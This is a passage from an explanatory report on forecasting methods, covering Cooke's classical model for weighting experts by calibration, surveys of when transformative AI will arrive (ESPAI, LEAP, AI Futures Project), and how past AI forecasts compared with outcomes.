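| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | The best score possible with ten questions |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | No misses |
| 0, 1, 6, 3 | 11.2 | 0.01 | Directional bias: figures mostly too low |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | Overconfidence |

Small differences between good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten questions. The expert whose medians are exactly right on four questions scores 0.39, and the other scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as below it. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about 0.05 as good.

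An expert with very wide ranges can pass this test without being of much use, like Ana with her constant forecast of rain. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges:

$$I=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the plausible range that the bin covers. The organisers usually define this range as the shortest interval that contains every expert's figures and the true value, plus 10% at each end. If this range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2 and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, regardless of whether either was right.

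Each expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her average informativeness, or is zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Accuracy affects the weights far more than informativeness does, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands and informativeness by a factor of about three.

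Finally, the organisers take the weighted average of the experts' distributions, which preserves any disagreement between them. Averaging the figures themselves would be simpler but can give a misleading result. If one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 and another answers 40, 50 and 60, an equally weighted average of the figures gives a 90% range of 22.5 to 42.5, most of which both experts consider unlikely.

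### A worked case from the Great Lakes

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of the damage done by invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway. The researchers needed to know what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would be worth if the Seaway had never opened, which nobody can observe.

Nine experts answered 13 test questions about 2006, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed, before government agencies had published the answers. The experts also answered 41 target questions about the same quantities in 2025, and about what those quantities would have been in both years without the invasive species.

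The nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from less than two in a billion to 0.45, and the most informative expert was also the least accurate. Only two experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. Their combined forecast had an accuracy score of 0.93, against 0.04 for a forecast that weighted all nine equally, but these scores came from the same 13 questions that had determined the weights. The two forecasts had similar medians, but the equally weighted forecast's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

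### What the validation studies found

Most experts fail the accuracy test. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professionally contracted studies from 2006 to March 2015, most with about ten test questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts passed by scoring above 0.05, whereas about 304 would have passed if all had been calibrated. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the collection to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts passed.

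Combining the experts' forecasts removes most of the problem, even without weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the equally weighted forecast scored above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies, and the performance-weighted forecast did so in 31. Overconfident experts tend to put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide.

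The weights are meant to improve the answers to the target questions, but researchers can rarely check whether they do. They have observed the true answers in none of the 33 studies and in only two of the 45 earlier ones. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten test questions.

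Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a probability of about 0.001. In the larger collection, performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. Their combined score, accuracy times informativeness, was typically 3.36 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but this fell to 1.44 times on questions that had been held back.

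The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Equal weights look at least as good for someone who mainly wants 90% ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparisons using the classical model's own scoring formula may favour it. A study by Eggstaff and colleagues partly answers this objection because it compared medians instead. Performance weights came closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions, but these predictions reuse the answers from 62 studies many times, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

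### Few questions and fewer experts

Often very few experts receive any weight, and in 13 of the 33 studies one expert received all of it. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight still contributes, because her answers help set the plausible range and show how much the result depends on who took part. Colson and Cooke add that including more experts often just dilutes the best one's answers.

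That defence is weaker if the choice of the best expert depends on a few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

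They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the experts' answers at random to create 1,000 imaginary panels. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it was in 20. So some experts really do answer a questionnaire better than others. This doesn't quite prove lasting skill, though, because someone with a wrong view of one underlying trend could do badly on every question that depends on it.

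Simulations suggest that the cut-off may do more harm than the weights. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, scored simulated panels on new questions with a different, proper scoring rule. Performance weights without a cut-off had 16% to 19% less error than equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, they had between 6% less error and 1% more.

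More test questions would make the weights steadier, but experts get tired. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions for a workshop of a day or longer, instead of the traditional eight to ten. Language models can answer more questions without tiring. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to an academic test, and accuracy rose from 85.85% with five test questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

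Extra questions help less if their answers share a cause. Suppose a study asks for the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in one year, and attacks surge worldwide. Most of the true values will be above the experts' medians, and a calibrated expert can fail the calibration test because of that one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of calibrated experts failed a test that should have failed 5%.

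Calleo estimates that the 21 test questions in a real study of political violence carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who had answered every question originally scored below 0.001, and correcting for the dependence between questions brought only one of them close to 0.05. The classical model had nevertheless given that expert, the best of a poor panel, 98% of the weight.

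Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05 on calibration. If shared causes had made the questions dependent and halved their effective number in every study, 53% of experts would still have scored below 0.05. So dependence between questions may explain some of the low scores, but probably not most of them.

### Protocols based on discussion

Other methods rely on experts correcting one another. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that the answers may converge without becoming more accurate, and that feedback works better when it includes the experts' reasons.

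In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them openly with a facilitator and then make final estimates in private. Discussion clears up misunderstandings about the question, and private final estimates reduce the pressure to agree. The organisers combine the final estimates with a formula, and can use Cooke's weights if they included test questions.

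Researchers have used such methods for AI risks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. One model of ransomware attacks required 50 such sets of estimates from each expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds simple calibration exercises to prepare the experts and includes superforecasters who question the experts' reasoning.

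### Could the method work for AI timelines?

No published AI timeline appears to use Cooke's weights. Organisers usually choose people by their credentials or by their forecasting record on other subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, required two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The superforecasters in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) qualified mainly through geopolitical tournaments.

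Credentials are a weak basis for weighting experts' judgements. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance on test questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against known outcomes as a "key unresolved challenge" for eliciting estimates of AI risks.

The closest attempt is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). About half the survey concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and the rest concerned real-world effects such as revenue (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*,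 which announced a second round, reports that the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

The organisers also asked respondents about their AI timelines, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* mentions a breakdown of the forecasts by timeline. The survey therefore has both inputs for the classical model, scorable short-range forecasts and longer-range beliefs from the same people. An analyst could weight each person's timeline by their score. But most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so the result would not represent AI researchers in general.

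Organisers could plausibly base test questions on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train AI systems, or AI companies' revenue. Benchmark results arrive quickly and measure ability directly, but a company's employees may already know how an unreleased model scored. Revenue reflects AI's effect on society more closely, but it also depends on prices and competition. Companies often keep their use of computing power secret, which would leave organisers with only an estimate to score answers against.

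Test questions must also resemble the target questions, which is harder to achieve. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they perform in their own field. The test questions were very close to the target in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), where experts estimated past changes in food prices before forecasting future ones. Organisers can't write such close test questions for transformative AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies the experts' lack of a track record as the main limitation of surveys on human-level AI.

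People who forecast next year's AI well may also forecast the next decade well. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on existential risks in 2022, and its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the relationship between short-range and medium-range accuracy as a question that the tournament's 2030 forecasts should help answer.

Questions that are relevant to a timeline are also often not independent of each other. Next year's benchmark scores, revenue and computing power are relevant because they all depend on the pace of AI progress, so an expert who misjudges that pace may err in the same direction on all of them. Under Calleo's model, if the errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. We might therefore learn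 little more from fifty questions about 2027 than whether an expert guessed that year's pace correctly. Spreading the questions over several years would help more than adding questions about the same year.

Hanea and Nane argue that test questions should have exactly the same form as the target question, which for a timeline means asking for dates. This causes two further problems. First, organisers can't wait for every milestone to arrive before they score the answers. Suppose a calibrated expert gives each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within a year. On average two will arrive, both near the early end of her ranges. Scoring only those two would wrongly suggest that she expects progress too late. Second, an expert who sees a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives can't give a year by which it is 95% likely to have arrived.

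The right kind of expertise may not exist. Colson and Cooke note that this can happen when an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour, and the arrival of transformative AI depends on what companies and governments decide.

For now, test questions would be more useful as a check on AI experts than as a source of weights. The organisers of a survey could include at least 15 test questions whose answers would become known over several years, then publish the scores of individuals and of the equally weighted forecast. They could also calculate the timeline with and without performance weights. If the two results differed by decades, readers would know that the weighted timeline depended on a few people's answers to a short test.

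## Surveys that ask when transformative AI will arrive

Most discussions of expert AI timelines draw on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The result people usually quote, from the 2023 round, is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts and its co-authors calculated that year from many people's answers to several questions. Answers to a very similar question in the same survey put the 50% date at 2116.

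### The four rounds

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun of the first, with almost identical questions for authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In both rounds, the 50% date for AI being able to do all tasks was about 2060.

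AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers the third round, in which 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions in October 2023. AI Impacts reported that in only fourteen months the expected dates had moved earlier by one to five decades, depending on the question. The date for all tasks moved about 13 years earlier, to 2047. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so part of the change could come from asking different people.

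The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the predicted dates moved earlier again. The answers were more than a year and a half old when published, so they don't reflect any AI developments in 2025 or 2026.

### From three answers to one date

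For timing questions, AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year. They then pool the curves, which in the published results meant averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

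The analysts need fitted curves because half the answers are years and half are probabilities. Fitting also lets them compare survey rounds, since "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each one.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the 2023 answers to test how much each step matters. The original analysts had fitted gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three given points. Some fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points exactly, but the pooled result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

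Pooling matters much more. Suppose three respondents give these probabilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2040 | 0% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 67% | 90% |

The mean gives a higher chance of early arrival than the median does, and a lower chance of arrival by 2100, because a single extreme answer can shift it in either direction. Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he examined. His preferred analysis uses the median and combines the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table compares it with the original method.

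| Milestone | Pooling | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 for occupations differs from the published 2116 because Adamczewski's version of the original method is slightly different. The year 2843 is so late because the method averages the respondents' curves, and the mean can't reach 80% while a large minority of them are still near zero.

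Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose it because it conveniently gives the same curve whether he pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which some statisticians recommend and which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. He couldn't apply it to ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled probability zero.

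The earlier evidence on overconfidence gives some reason to keep the mean. In Cooke's studies, most experts gave ranges that were too narrow, and averaging their distributions widened the result enough to correct for this. The median produces a narrower distribution, which for ESPAI means less time between the 20% and 80% dates. The survey provides no evidence that researchers know the date that precisely.

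### All tasks and all occupations

The two ESPAI milestones differ mainly in that one is defined by tasks and the other by occupations. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

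An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complex task. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labor can't be less likely by any given year than high-level machine intelligence. The median answers from 2023 are the other way round:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
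| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the groups who saw each version should have held similar views. Yet one group gave a 30% chance that machines will do all tasks within 20 years, while the other gave a 2% chance that machines will do all occupations in that time. At least one of these figures would have to move by 14 points or more to make them coherent. We know this without waiting 20 years, because no outcome could make both figures right.

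The questions did differ in two other ways. Before the question about tasks, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. That can't explain much, because if the chance is 30% without a disruption, the overall chance can be as low as 2% only if a disruption is at least 93% likely. A more plausible cause is that respondents who saw the question about all occupations had first answered questions about particular ones. Thinking about how a machine would replace a surgeon may make people more cautious than thinking about "tasks" in general.

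Asking for years instead of probabilities also changes the answers. People asked for a year gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks within 20 years, while people asked for a probability gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. Asking for probabilities always gave later dates in the survey. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent who was asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance. Of those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

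Incoherent answers can't all be well calibrated, but the incoherence doesn't show which answer to correct. A planner who trusts the answers about tasks should prepare several decades earlier than one who trusts the answers about occupations, and the survey provides no reason for choosing either. The difference in wording also changes the published dates by 69 years, about five times the widely noticed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

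Writers mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. This is his main reason for combining the answers to the two questions, since he expects readers to remember a single date however the results are presented. His suggested summary is that full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Combining the answers prevents writers from quoting only one of them, but the answers are still inconsistent, and the combined midpoint of 2073 is far from both. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable.

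### Who answers, and how much they disagree

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, offered them $50 each, and received answers from about 15%. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that this response rate is normal for such a large survey and that nonresponse probably did not bias the results much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey.

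Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84%. The Asia-educated group expected machines to do all tasks earlier than other respondents did, so if everyone had responded, the forecast date would probably have been earlier. But gaps of this size have little effect on the average. A group that makes up a tenth of researchers and responds at 66% of the average rate provides 6.6% of the answers instead of 10%. If its members' probabilities were 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the average would be less than one point too low.

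It is harder to tell whether people's opinions affected their decision to respond. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away may not want to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. As a check, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the extinction figure, but it doesn't show whether people who expect human-level AI soon were more likely to respond.

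Whom a survey asks can matter more than who declines to answer. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the American public and employees of the AI company Anthropic whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. About 39% of US adults and 91% of the staff expected this. The staff may have seen models that the public hasn't, which is a reason to listen to them, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company.

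Disagreement is just as wide among people with similar jobs. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of the curves fitted to ESPAI answers give less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter give more than 60%. Readers can miss this spread because the published graphs show a narrow 95% band around the average curve. The band shows the uncertainty in the average, which is small because the survey had so many respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

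For all occupations, the fitted curves form two large groups in 2080 and 2100, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%, though the survey did not ask about those years. If the curves match what the researchers believe, many of them will have been almost certain and wrong whatever happens, so many are probably overconfident. AI Impacts accepts that predictions this far apart must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the pooled forecast could still be good. It recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

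### LEAP and its 2039 figure

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions largely the same people in repeated waves. This lets the institute distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded, which is hard to do with ESPAI. The panel's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

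Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. And running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical tasks.)

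The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it did happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years are conditional on arrival before 2100, so to get an overall probability we have to multiply by 80%. For 2039:

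$$0.80\times0.25=0.20$$

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | about 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, which readers could easily mistake for an overall date.

These overall figures are approximate because they are products of medians. The proper method is to multiply each panellist's two answers and then take the median of the products. Suppose the first of three panellists gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional 10% by 2039, for an overall probability of 8%. The second gives 40% and 25%, which makes 10%, and the third gives 95% and 60%, which makes 57%. The median answers are 80% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 20%, but the median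 of the three products is only 10%.

The shortcut is exact if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person then gives the median answer to both. The rankings are probably similar, since people who think AGI would come early are likely to be surer that it will come at all. So 20% is a reasonable estimate, and the institute could calculate the exact figure from the individual answers.

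### Forecasting a vote

A panel vote settles whether AGI exists, which people might otherwise argue about endlessly, since nobody is going to test an AI system in every non-physical occupation. The Chinese earthquake panel's "marginally predicted" earthquake shows what can happen when forecasters leave a boundary vague. But a vote also adds uncertainty. The panel might take years to agree that AGI exists, or might agree too early because a system is impressive. If a company had such a system but didn't sell it, the system wouldn't count.

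Forecasts of votes can also confuse readers. The blogger titotal criticised how the institute reported an earlier LEAP question about the pace of AI progress up to 2030. Panellists had forecast what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of events, and the institute at first presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. It later corrected the wording. Vote shares and probabilities can be very different, since a panellist who is certain that 20% of the panel will vote for the fastest scenario gives that scenario no chance of winning the vote. Wave 8 avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

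LEAP's overall 50% date for AGI, in the late 2050s, falls between ESPAI's 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although the LEAP experts answered two and a half years later. We might expect LEAP's date to be earlier than both, since its AGI should be easier to reach in most respects. It excludes physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks and allows a higher cost. LEAP's requirements for a commercial system and a majority vote may explain some of the discrepancy. Because different people answered the two surveys, the discrepancy isn't strictly incoherence, but it is another sign that the dates depend heavily on how organisers ask the question.

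Even within Wave 8, the estimate depends on the question. The institute also asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that the effect would be on the level of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on the level of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two estimates are compatible, since AI could transform society before it masters every office job. But the question about effects is closer to the usual meaning of transformative AI, and anyone who used it would start from a much higher probability.

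The experts also expected slightly larger effects than when they first answered this question nine months earlier. Their average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Experts in LEAP also disagree widely. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across that year's questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

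### The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates

The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes scenarios, forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, expects AI to reach similar milestones decades sooner. Its members publish their own forecasts, which changed quickly during 2026. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August the dates were slightly earlier still, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were somewhat more confident in them because they had added new methods.

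The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would roughly prefer to have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

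Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

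They then projected the trend in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Several of the projections depend on the same recent estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent projections would. Some of those estimates come from AI companies' own reports, and if the estimates are too high, most of the dates will be too early. The Parkfield forecast also had a narrow range because a few points lay close to a line.

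The gap between this group and LEAP is even wider than the difference in dates, because this group's milestone is harder to reach. Lifland and colleagues define AI that can automate all white-collar work as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would easily pass LEAP's test of ability. They give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

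New evidence explains only a little of this. The LEAP experts answered in the spring, before METR's report, but Kokotajlo's dates were already far earlier than theirs by then. Some of the gap could come from LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel agree. Another part comes from an assumption, since the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 supposes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If the same assumption applies to white-collar work, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival before 2028, a 50% forecast becomes

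$$0.75\times0.50=37.5\%$$

which is still far above anything the LEAP medians imply for that date.

Most of the gap is therefore a real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues have spent much more time on the subject than a typical survey respondent, and effort seems to have made the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project more accurate. But people who expect transformative AI very soon are also the most likely to take up this kind of work. Averaging the two forecasts would produce a date that almost nobody in either group believes. If one group's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out more accurate, that would be a better reason to favour it than the time it had spent on the subject.

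## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI yet, but many shorter-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2022. Most of the forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests. Their record on AI's economic effects is mixed, and several famous predictions failed because the people who made them expected too much.

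### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, answered 172 questions related to threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

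Four of the 38 questions concerned AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
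| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

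The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so their better AI results may come as much from optimism about their own subject as from knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and it did not beat the trend algorithm.

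The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on the four AI tests, yet it scored well overall, which shows how much an average depends on the mix of questions.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views about long-range risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. With only 38 questions to measure accuracy, it could have missed a weak relationship. A better test will come in 2030, when more of the questions fall due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

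### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 expected much faster progress than most AI researchers did. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of these ranges contained it.

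| Question | Value shown at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
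| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after it published the review, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.)

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly right. Experts in Cooke's studies and in the COVID-19 survey did much worse. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The result is also based on only five outcomes, all from the same year.

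The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was excellent partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it.

The largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave respondents an old figure for the three companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for two fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew to 4.8 times its starting level in a single year, which few people expected.

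Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where many respondents doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It was judging its own products, so these outcomes are a less independent test of the forecasts than revenue.

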